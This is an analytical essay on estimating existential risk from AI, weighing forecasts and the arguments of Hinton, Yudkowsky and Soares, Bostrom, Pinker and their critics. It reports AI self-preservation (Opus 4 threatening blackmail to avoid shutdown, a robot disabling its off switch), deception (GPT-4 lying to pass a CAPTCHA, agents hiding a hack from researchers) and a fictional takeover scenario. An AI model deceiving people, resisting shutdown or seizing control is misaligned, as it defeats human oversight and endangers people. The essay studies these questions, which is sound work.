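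The two sides disagreed partly because they had different ideas about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Of the questions whose answers could change forecasts on both sides, the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

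Another informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. It makes sense to wait for peers if they are likely to notice new evidence first. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group can keep its opinion long after it should have changed it.

### Why outcomes hardly help

Suppose the year 2100 arrives and AI has not wiped out humanity. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%. The result favours the superforecasters, but only slightly:

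- 0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

A listener who had trusted the two figures equally would now have 50.7% confidence in the lower one. To favour it by a factor of ten, the listener would need about 86 results like this, since 1.027⁸⁶ ≈ 10. The 86 questions would have to be independent and have the same pair of forecasts, and none of the events could happen. A single event that did happen would favour the higher figure by a factor of about 7.9 (3 / 0.38) and cancel about 78 of the non-events.

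Humanity can go extinct only once, so forecasters cannot build a track record on 86 separate extinctions. They could answer that many questions about lesser rare events, such as dam failures or coups, but then the listener has to assume that skill at judging those events carries over to AI.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith tried to avoid guessing the whole answer at once, by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

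| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
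| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the premises. Raising each by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people can tell whether they believe something at 40% or at 50%, so ordinary vagueness can change the result nearly eightfold. Carlsmith called the original estimate "highly-unstable" and raised it to over 10% thirteen months later.

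The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the argument. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their overall estimate was 1%. They gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%, so even if the first three premises were certain, the product would be only half of their overall estimate. This mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because different people may doubt different premises, and a group's typical answers for each premise need not multiply to its typical total. But it means nobody can recover the group's overall estimate from its estimates for the premises.

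Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of each step makes the risk look too small. Splitting any prediction into ten steps and giving each a cautious 80% produces an estimate of 11%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, would rather split up the argument for survival. If humanity has to get six things right, with an 80% chance of each, its chance of survival is only 26%. Soares's own estimate of the risk was above 77%. Eli Lifland similarly argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith asks how to avoid a catastrophe when the real task is to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Both objections assume that disaster will happen unless people prevent it, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

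Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects from the other direction that single numbers hide how uncertain each step is. Suppose an argument has two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 1% or 81%. The average for each step is 41%, and multiplying the averages gives 17%. But in three of the four possible cases the risk is below 1%, and in the fourth it is 66%. Bates's own calculation gives a best estimate of 1.6% and a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%. This is a good reason to find out which case we are in, but a poor reason to relax, because someone who has to decide before finding out still faces the average risk, which is 17% in the example.

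### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. They don't object to the estimates as an academic exercise. But they think a government that imposes burdens on people, for instance by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification, and that a forecaster has only three ways to supply one.

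The first is past experience. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as candidates, but we can't learn from either whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for technological progress and how governments respond to it.

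That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation rather than quantitative models. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't justify trusting these judgements, because mistakes about very rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by Brier score, a judge would need about a trillion forecasts. The number is so high partly because they assume the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly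 from 0 to 100%, so the forecasters' methods differ on only one event in a hundred. Giving both the same set of rare events would take far fewer questions, as the figure of 86 suggests, but nobody has run even that test for extinction.

They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because some scoring rules penalize forecasts that are too low much more than forecasts that are too high. But they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That political principle isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low. They would also trust superforecasters over AI experts, although the superforecasters predicted results on the tournament's AI benchmarks less accurately.

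### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) answers that the critics make forecasts too, but in words instead of numbers. Hickman, who worked on the tournament, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. She asks by how much. A reader of their essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. This is a strong objection to their policy advice, but it doesn't make anyone's p(doom) more reliable.

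Hickman also argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, newspapers published articles confidently saying it wouldn't happen, while the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Unlike people forecasting extinction, though, these forecasters could watch the troops gather and found out within weeks whether they were right.

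One of Hickman's own examples shows how easily people make mistakes with tiny probabilities. In it, someone puts extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Writing the numbers down at least lets readers spot such a mistake, which they couldn't do if the risk were only described as "negligible".

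The most important reply is that a government can't avoid taking a position on the probability. Carlsmith observes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody makes a forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.1%. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never estimated it.

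In the same example, how precise the estimate must be depends on what the rule costs. At $10 billion, someone who puts the chance at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% should both support the rule. At $100 billion, the threshold would be 1% and they would disagree. At $1 trillion, it would be 10% and both should oppose the rule. So governments can sometimes act sensibly on a wide range of estimates, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The harder problem is that the "tenth" is also a guess, and experts argue about it much less than about p(doom).

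*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the most powerful AI if some risk remained. The planner would accept that risk only if human welfare kept rising without limit as wealth grew. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists. Their warning applies most to people who count every possible future life as part of the loss, but anyone who relies on a "low" probability still has to explain why it isn't a thousand times lower.

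Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping numerical estimates but separating evidence from ignorance. In Lohn's example, a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. The visible sides alone suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against, is 4/6.

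A 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe could likewise come from someone with strong evidence on both sides or from someone with almost no evidence on either. Lohn shows that sceptics at 0.1% and concerned experts at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had far more evidence against it. In practice they probably disagree about the evidence in favour as well, given how differently they treat the extinction of other species. Experts using the method would have to explain what their numbers mean, but they would still have to invent the inputs, and Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining their answers can produce different results.

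### Forecasts that can be scored sooner

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of more ordinary events, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of May and June 2026 included several such forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

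If such an event ever happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Combined with the first answers, this implies roughly a one in three chance of such an event by 2035, so the forecast may not take decades to test. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about such an event, which suggests that their low estimates for extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

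However, a disaster that killed 50 people would be little evidence about one that killed 800 million. The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Scores on forecasts of the smaller event could show who understands accidents and cyberattacks, but not who is right about whether the larger catastrophe is five times as likely if AI progress is rapid.

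Two other questions are closer to the points on which the camps disagree. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, though it will rest on one man's opinion. The other question bears on how well society responds to danger. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

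## The arguments of prominent people who warn, and their critics

No forecaster has a track record on AI takeovers, so listeners have to judge the arguments. The best-known people who warn of a takeover have made their arguments in interviews, a popular book, academic philosophy and newspaper essays. The quality varies a lot, sometimes within one person's work.

### Hinton on who controls whom

In a BBC radio interview that ZME Science reports, Hinton asked how many examples people knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". He usually answers that there is only one, a mother and her baby. Written out, the argument has four premises:

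1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people.
2. People will give them goals and let them choose their own subgoals.
3. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so the systems will adopt both as subgoals.
4. Less intelligent beings almost never control more intelligent ones, so people won't be able to stop them.

The third premise is a plain statement of instrumental convergence. At an event that MIT Sloan reported on, Hinton called control a good subgoal "because it helps you achieve other goals".

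Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a more recent example from Hinton, in which people ask an AI system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Hinton says a moderately intelligent system would decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in and probably didn't mean for it to kill them. He therefore doesn't expect the most capable systems to misunderstand their instructions, as in Russell's example of the cancer cure. He still expects them to take control, because "that's the way to get stuff done".

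The fourth premise is the weakest. It generalises from animals, but no animal has designed a more intelligent one, chosen what it learned, or tested thousands of copies before releasing one. Intelligence also isn't the same as power, and many brilliant people work for less brilliant bosses because the bosses control the money and the law. A defender of Hinton can reply that the differences in intelligence between people are tiny next to the gap between humans and a superintelligence, and that a clever enough employee might end up controlling the money. Both sides are reasoning about a case with no close precedent. The comparison with animals is a good reason to doubt that humans would automatically stay in charge, but we can't use it to work out whether the chance of losing control is 2% or 50%.

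### AI as a mother

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed a remedy based on the single exception. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it. He reasons that a mother is more capable than her baby but lets its needs direct her because she cares about it, and that a superintelligent system that cared about people would likewise protect them. The system would also choose to keep caring, since losing the instinct could lead to those people's deaths.

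Futurism's *Mommy Issues* calls the theory strange, and a columnist at TechCentral.ie calls it sexist, though perhaps not intentionally so. Neither complaint addresses whether it would work. The more serious problem is that Hinton has described the result he wants but not a method for getting it. Evolution gave mothers their attachment over millions of years, and nobody knows how to train an equivalent into a machine and check that it is really there. A developer who could do that would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Hinton's argument that a system would have reason to keep this instinct is sound, but it applies equally to a bad goal.

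It is also unclear whether success would avoid a takeover. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". But mothers routinely overrule their babies, and an AI system that permanently overruled adults against their wishes would have lasting control over human affairs, even if it looked after everyone well. Hinton may accept this as the least bad option. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful.

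### The radiologists

Hinton's most famous checkable prediction is from 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). Over the following decade the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, and the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that there is now "a huge shortage". *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts the prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this is weaker evidence because technicians mostly operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

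The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton say this in 2016 and found the argument compelling at the time, but Hinton had drawn a conclusion about a whole job from a forecast about one task. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans quotes the conclusion he and his co-authors later reached in their book *Prediction Machines*, that people would still be needed to choose which image to take, use live images during procedures, interpret the machine's output, train machines on new technology, and overrule the machine when they knew something it didn't.

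Cantrill (2026) argues in *Fool's Expertise* that the same mistake runs through warnings of AI catastrophe. In Cantrill's view, Hinton knew how machines recognise images but hadn't asked what radiologists do, and a catastrophe involves a long chain of causes in which expertise on one link doesn't carry over to the next. This is what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing, and the radiology case is a good example. Hinton misjudged how a technical ability would fit into an institution, and Carlsmith's second and fifth steps require many judgments of that kind.

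Hinton has admitted part of the error. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and doctors to interpret most images together. His claim about performance could plausibly have been only about image analysis, but that doesn't justify his advice to stop training people, which made sense only if the whole job was about to disappear. A prediction with a direction but no date also can't be proven wrong, and a trainee radiologist complains in The New Republic that such predictions "can always be updated". Hinton has, however, set a new deadline of another 10 or 15 years, so people will be able to check his new prediction.

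One wrong prediction about radiology doesn't show that "all of [Hinton's] predictions have been wrong", as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026. Hinton spent decades backing neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. Critics picked the radiology case, and admirers pick neural networks, because of how each turned out.

### Hinton's changing probabilities

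Hinton used to put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In December 2024 he raised his estimate to 10–20% for human extinction within three decades, because progress was faster than he had expected (Irish Examiner, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*). That same year he also gave a figure of over 50%, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, before allowing for the views of less worried colleagues. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate as 20% for catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. At a constant yearly risk, that would be about 28% over 30 years, well above his usual range of 10–20%. In another interview he put the chance of a takeover at "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%" (Fortune). By November 2026 he had stopped giving a number and told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating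 humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Most of the movement in Hinton's estimates probably comes from differences in the questions and from how much weight he gives his colleagues. He calls his numbers wild guesses, so it isn't inconsistent for them to change, but it is a problem when he rests an argument on them. Huang objected that the 10–20% was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's answer that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He is right about buses, but a bus company could measure the crash rate, and a passenger could walk instead. The comparison works only if the 10% is roughly right, which is what Huang disputes. Huang's own remark is no better grounded, since the lack of a scientific basis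 for 10% doesn't scientifically establish that the risk is zero.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares runs it. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant literally. They claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every human being will die. They want an international halt. The argument goes roughly like this:

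1. Nothing prevents machines from becoming far more intelligent than humans, and companies are trying to build such machines.
2. Developers grow modern AI rather than designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can read a system's goals from the numbers.
3. Training a system to behave well doesn't give it the goals its trainers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception. It gave them a taste for energy-rich food, and they invented sweeteners with no calories.
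4. Hardly any of the strange goals that could result would be best served by a world with free, living humans in it.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
6. Developers can't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure kills everyone.

The middle of the book is a story about an AI system called Sable. Its developer leaves it running on a huge number of chips to work on hard mathematics. Sable works out how to hide its intentions, copies itself outside the company, and gathers money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered virus that causes cancers. The survivors rely more and more on AI for treatments and labour, until Sable no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim events will go this way. They compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, in which an amateur can predict who will win but not the moves.

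The chess comparison leaves out Sable's bad starting position. A chess program starts with equal pieces and perfect information about the board, whereas Sable starts with no body, factories or legal rights, in a world where experiments take time and plans go wrong for reasons nobody could have calculated. More intelligence surely helps, but the comparison takes for granted that it helps enough to overcome these disadvantages, which is the point in dispute.

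The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who takes AI risk seriously, criticised the third premise in a short review. Evolution couldn't look ahead, inspect its products or correct them, whereas developers can test a system in thousands of situations, look inside it to some extent, and retrain it when it misbehaves. MacAskill also objected that the book treats imperfect alignment as catastrophic misalignment. A system could have slightly wrong goals without aiming to kill anyone, like Thorstad's system that overvalues green tea.

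Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, criticized the sixth premise. She argued that if AI improves gradually, developers will get many warnings from systems too weak to kill everyone, and can use each generation to study the next. The older version of the argument relied on an intelligence explosion to rule this out. Collier complained that the new book says little about such an explosion, though its argument still needs to rule out gradual learning. Max Harms, who works at the same institute as the book's two authors, replied that the argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. He said that even with gradual progress, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and everything developers have learned by then will come from systems too weak to do so.

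Harms is right that such a line exists, but it matters less if the systems on either side of it are very similar. Engineers regularly cross lines of this kind. An aeroplane's first flight with paying passengers, for example, is usually safe because it closely resembles the last test flight. The disagreement comes down to whether a system that behaves well when it can't win will behave differently when it can. Unlike an aeroplane, an AI system might be able to tell which side of the line it is on. That makes the sixth premise more plausible than Collier allows, though far from certain.

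Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, also reviewed the book. In 2023 he had told AFP that the existential threats might be "overblown", but he also warned that companies were developing AI too fast (The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023)). These views are consistent, because someone can accept the second premise and most of the third, want much stricter regulation, and still think extinction unlikely.

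The book makes a respectable case that building superintelligence soon would be reckless, but it doesn't come close to showing that everyone would die. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs four independent premises, a person has to be almost 99% sure of each one. Soares would answer, as he did to Carlsmith, that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. But well-informed people dispute the premises about goals and about who wins, and no experiment has tested them on a system more capable than humans.

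### Bostrom's argument and Thorstad's reply

Bostrom's version is more careful, though most people know it from a cartoonish example, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells. Somebody tells a superintelligent system to make paper clips, and it takes resources from everything else to make more of them. When people try to stop it, the system works out that being stopped would mean fewer paper clips, so it fights them and wins. Bostrom chose a silly goal to make clear that the story doesn't depend on paper clips.

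The general argument moves through three claims, which Thorstad separates:

1. Having power and resources would help an agent to achieve almost any final goal.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore try to get them.
3. They would try hard enough to cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad accepts the first claim, that power is useful, but thinks supporters move too quickly from it to the other two. Being president would help a person achieve almost any political aim, but most people with political aims never run for office. Running is demanding, it would conflict with other things they value, and many don't think that way. Even those who do run usually don't attempt a coup. To show that AI systems would seek power catastrophically, supporters need evidence of what training puts into those systems, beyond the fact that power is useful.

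Bostrom's defenders can reply that humans are a poor comparison for AI, because humans have many values that restrain one another, while developers reward AI agents for finishing tasks. On this view, the more strongly a system is driven to finish a task and the better it plans, the more likely it is to do whatever helps it finish. This is a reasonable guess about the effects of training. It also makes the dispute empirical, and tests of AI systems have begun to provide evidence.

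The Brookings article describes some of the evidence. An agent that researchers rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. When researchers asked GPT-4 to get past a test designed to keep machines out, it hired a person to do it and pretended to have poor eyesight. In a test scenario, Anthropic's Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down before it had finished its work. The article also makes the sceptical claim that AI systems are tools that do only what people tell them to do, but examples like these count against it. They support Thorstad's second claim in some circumstances, but none of them supports the third.

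Thorstad separately objects to the idea that AI would improve itself until it is as far above humans as humans are above mice. He calls this an extraordinary claim, citing the slowing growth of computer hardware and the falling productivity of research. Recent progress has weakened this objection, since METR's time horizons kept rising fast in 2026 regardless of any hardware slowdown. But a few years of rapid growth don't establish that it will continue until machines are that far ahead. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on AI getting that far ahead, because it requires only systems that beat the best humans at work that confers power.

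The Brookings article has held up less well than Thorstad's. In July 2025 it said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By the end of that year, the best AI score on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research tasks in Epoch AI's review, was higher than the human experts' score.

### Harari's aeroplane

The historian Yuval Noah Harari reached far more readers than Bostrom or Thorstad. In March 2023, Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened an essay in *The New York Times* by asking readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They based the comparison on the 2022 AI Impacts survey and described the respondents as more than 700 leading academics and researchers behind the top AI companies.

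The survey can't support that. It went to conference authors, many of whom had no part in building the leading systems. Only 162 of them were asked the version of the question about loss of control, which had a median answer of 10%. The median for the broader version was 5%. The researchers were also guessing, whereas aeronautical engineers can draw on wind tunnels, test flights and a century of accident reports.

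Harari's other well-known claim is that a machine that masters language has got into the operating system of civilisation, because people hold laws, religions and money together with stories. This draws on his knowledge as a historian, and it bears on a part of the takeover argument that computer scientists tend to skip. But his evidence is mostly that AI can write fluently. It takes several more steps to show that fluent machines would gain lasting control of courts, banks or churches, since many eloquent people have failed to do so.

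### The four tests

| Speaker | Relevant competence | Track record | Interests | Argument others can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | How neural networks learn; much less on institutions | Early faith in neural networks; a bad miss on radiologists | No longer employed by an AI company; his public role now centres on the warning | Partly. Tests can look for unwanted subgoals, but not for what a superintelligence would do |
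| Yudkowsky and Soares | Long study of alignment theory; did not build the leading systems | Few dated predictions precise enough to score | Their careers, their institute and their book all rest on the danger | Yes, and critics have found weak premises |
| Bostrom | Analysing arguments | Described unwanted subgoals years before tests found them in language models; few dated forecasts | Much of his reputation comes from the subject | Yes. Thorstad's objection shows where to look |
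| Harari | History of institutions and beliefs | Few precise predictions about AI | Sells books and gives lectures on it | The survey claim, yes, and it fails; the claim about language is vague |

Bostrom does best on the fourth test, which matters most here, although his record includes no forecast that anyone could score. Critics have interests too. Huang sells the chips that AI companies use to train their systems, and Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor.

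### Which of the alleged faults hold

Critics make similar complaints about the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. They narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each one. They report that many of the papers treat AI as a rival human, use vague definitions of AGI, and put numbers on events that nobody can calculate. Almost none discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritise.

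Their description of the literature is more convincing than their conclusion. They usually write "many" or "a considerable proportion" without a count, so readers can't tell how common each fault is. They also acknowledge that critical papers seem to appear in places their search didn't cover. A poor argument for a claim doesn't make the claim implausible. If 81 papers ignore the supply of chips, we still don't know whether it would prevent a takeover.

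They rightly object to papers that assume machines will become conscious, but this complaint doesn't apply to the main argument. None of Carlsmith's steps mentions consciousness, and a system could plan, deceive and acquire resources without any inner experience. Their complaint about false precision is valid for both pessimistic and optimistic papers. Their examples include one paper that concludes AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another that speculates language-based agents could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%.

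Using analogies as proof is a common fault. Hinton has compared AI to a tiger cub, to alien beings and to a mother, and has compared humans to three-year-olds whom an adult controls with sweets. These comparisons can't all be good guides, because tigers, aliens and mothers treat the weak differently. The analogies to evolution in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and to an aeroplane in Harari's essay have the same weakness. Analogies can suggest what to test, and the ones about unwanted goals have led to experiments, but they can't show how likely an outcome is.

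Vivid scenarios are a less serious fault, at least on the writers' part. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sable's story is an illustration, and Bostrom never predicted a world full of paper clips. Readers may still become more confident than the argument justifies, because a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely. The AI Impacts survey answers about loss of control suggest that researchers make this mistake too.

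The most serious gap in these warnings is the missing explanation of how a capable AI would cause extinction. Hinton told Channel 4 News that there would be "many ways" for a superintelligent AI to get rid of people, but did not elaborate. Cantrill recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to work out the steps for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate manipulation. They consulted 11 colleagues, including six on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons, and deliberately left out AI experts. They asked what an AI would need to be able to do, rather than predicting what AI will be able to do. They arrived at four demanding requirements: the system would need to aim at extinction, have access to critical physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people well enough to avoid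 detection.

Cantrill treats the study as reassurance, but the RAND team could not rule out extinction in every scenario, and they took no position on whether AI will acquire those four abilities. Their work is the kind of conditional expertise Ballantyne recommends. They also examined extinction, whereas a takeover could leave everyone alive and be easier to achieve. Nobody in this section has described in comparable detail how a permanent loss of control could happen.

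Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has most weakened a different criticism, that unwanted subgoals and deception exist only in philosophers' imaginations. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hinton, as reported by Ma, people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and the agents also learned to work together and conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers. In September, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards. Hinton told the *Guardian* that people used to dismiss rogue agents talking to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

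Not all of this has happened. The agents were pursuing a hacking task that people had given them, and Cantrill points out that they got out through an ordinary containment failure that a competent security team could have prevented. The attack doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have kept seeking it indefinitely, and people discovered the attack and responded. But Carlsmith's fourth step begins with deployed systems gaining access and influence in ways nobody intended, and a sceptic can no longer call that part pure speculation, though the evidence for the fifth step has barely changed.

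Whether these warnings can be refuted depends on the statement. Nobody will ever refute "more than 1% and less than 99%", and "a significant chance" is nearly as hard to refute. The Yudkowsky and Soares thesis is hard to test decisively because, if it is true, nobody would survive to record the result. However, years of increasingly capable systems that stayed honest when they believed nobody was watching would count against their third premise. Hinton has recently made a claim that can be tested much sooner. According to Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, he warned in November that AI could cause a major incident before the end of 2027, for instance by knocking out banking or electricity for a while. Because he said "could", the absence of such an incident wouldn't strictly prove him wrong, but it would count against him. If one did occur, it would support his judgment about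 accidents and cyberattacks, but it would be much weaker evidence about extinction.

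## The arguments of prominent people who dismiss the danger, and their critics

The best-known people who dismiss the danger dispute different steps of the takeover argument, and some concede more than their headlines suggest. Steven Pinker denies that intelligent machines would want power. Yann LeCun agrees, and says today's language models will never be intelligent enough to take power anyway. Gary Marcus expects AI to kill some people, but doesn't expect it to kill everyone by 2030. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think new technology spreads through society too slowly for machines to seize control.

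### Pinker on intelligence and ambition

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Pinker (2015) accepts that reasoning is a physical process and has no doubt that machines can think, but he objects to the motives that stories of AI takeover give them. He complains that these stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat*). He argues that humans are both intelligent and domineering because natural selection made them compete. Nobody has bred AI systems that way, so he sees no reason to expect them to have both traits.

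He also argues, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and an adapted extract, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would be clever enough to work out what people meant by their instructions. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over* quotes him calling a system "artificially stupid" if it turns people into paper clips because it ignores every goal but one, and saying that no advanced society would put it in charge of anything.

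The second argument works against the crudest scenarios, such as Russell's example of a machine that is asked to cure cancer and misreads a request any current chatbot would understand. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it, as Hinton already assumes in his recent version of the warning.

Russell has a well-known reply to the argument about motives, which is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In an online exchange with LeCun and others in 2019, he described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off on the way, and that it can disable the switch at no cost:

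- Leave the switch alone: 99% chance of coffee
- Disable the switch: 100% chance of coffee

A robot that maximises its reward disables its off switch, even though it has no survival instinct or wish to dominate anyone. Pinker's premise that intelligence doesn't determine goals is therefore not reassuring. Bostrom accepts the same premise but thinks it is part of the problem, because it means a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.

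LeCun answered that developers would add safeguards to the robot's objective. This is easy in the example, where the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off. It will leave the switch alone if the penalty for disabling it is greater than 0.01 of the value of a coffee. If the chance were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5. The example shows that a motive for resisting control can arise without evolution, but not that developers will fail to outweigh it. The third step of Carlsmith's argument is about whether they can outweigh it for every harmful option a capable system might find, including options nobody has thought of. Pinker hardly discusses this step.

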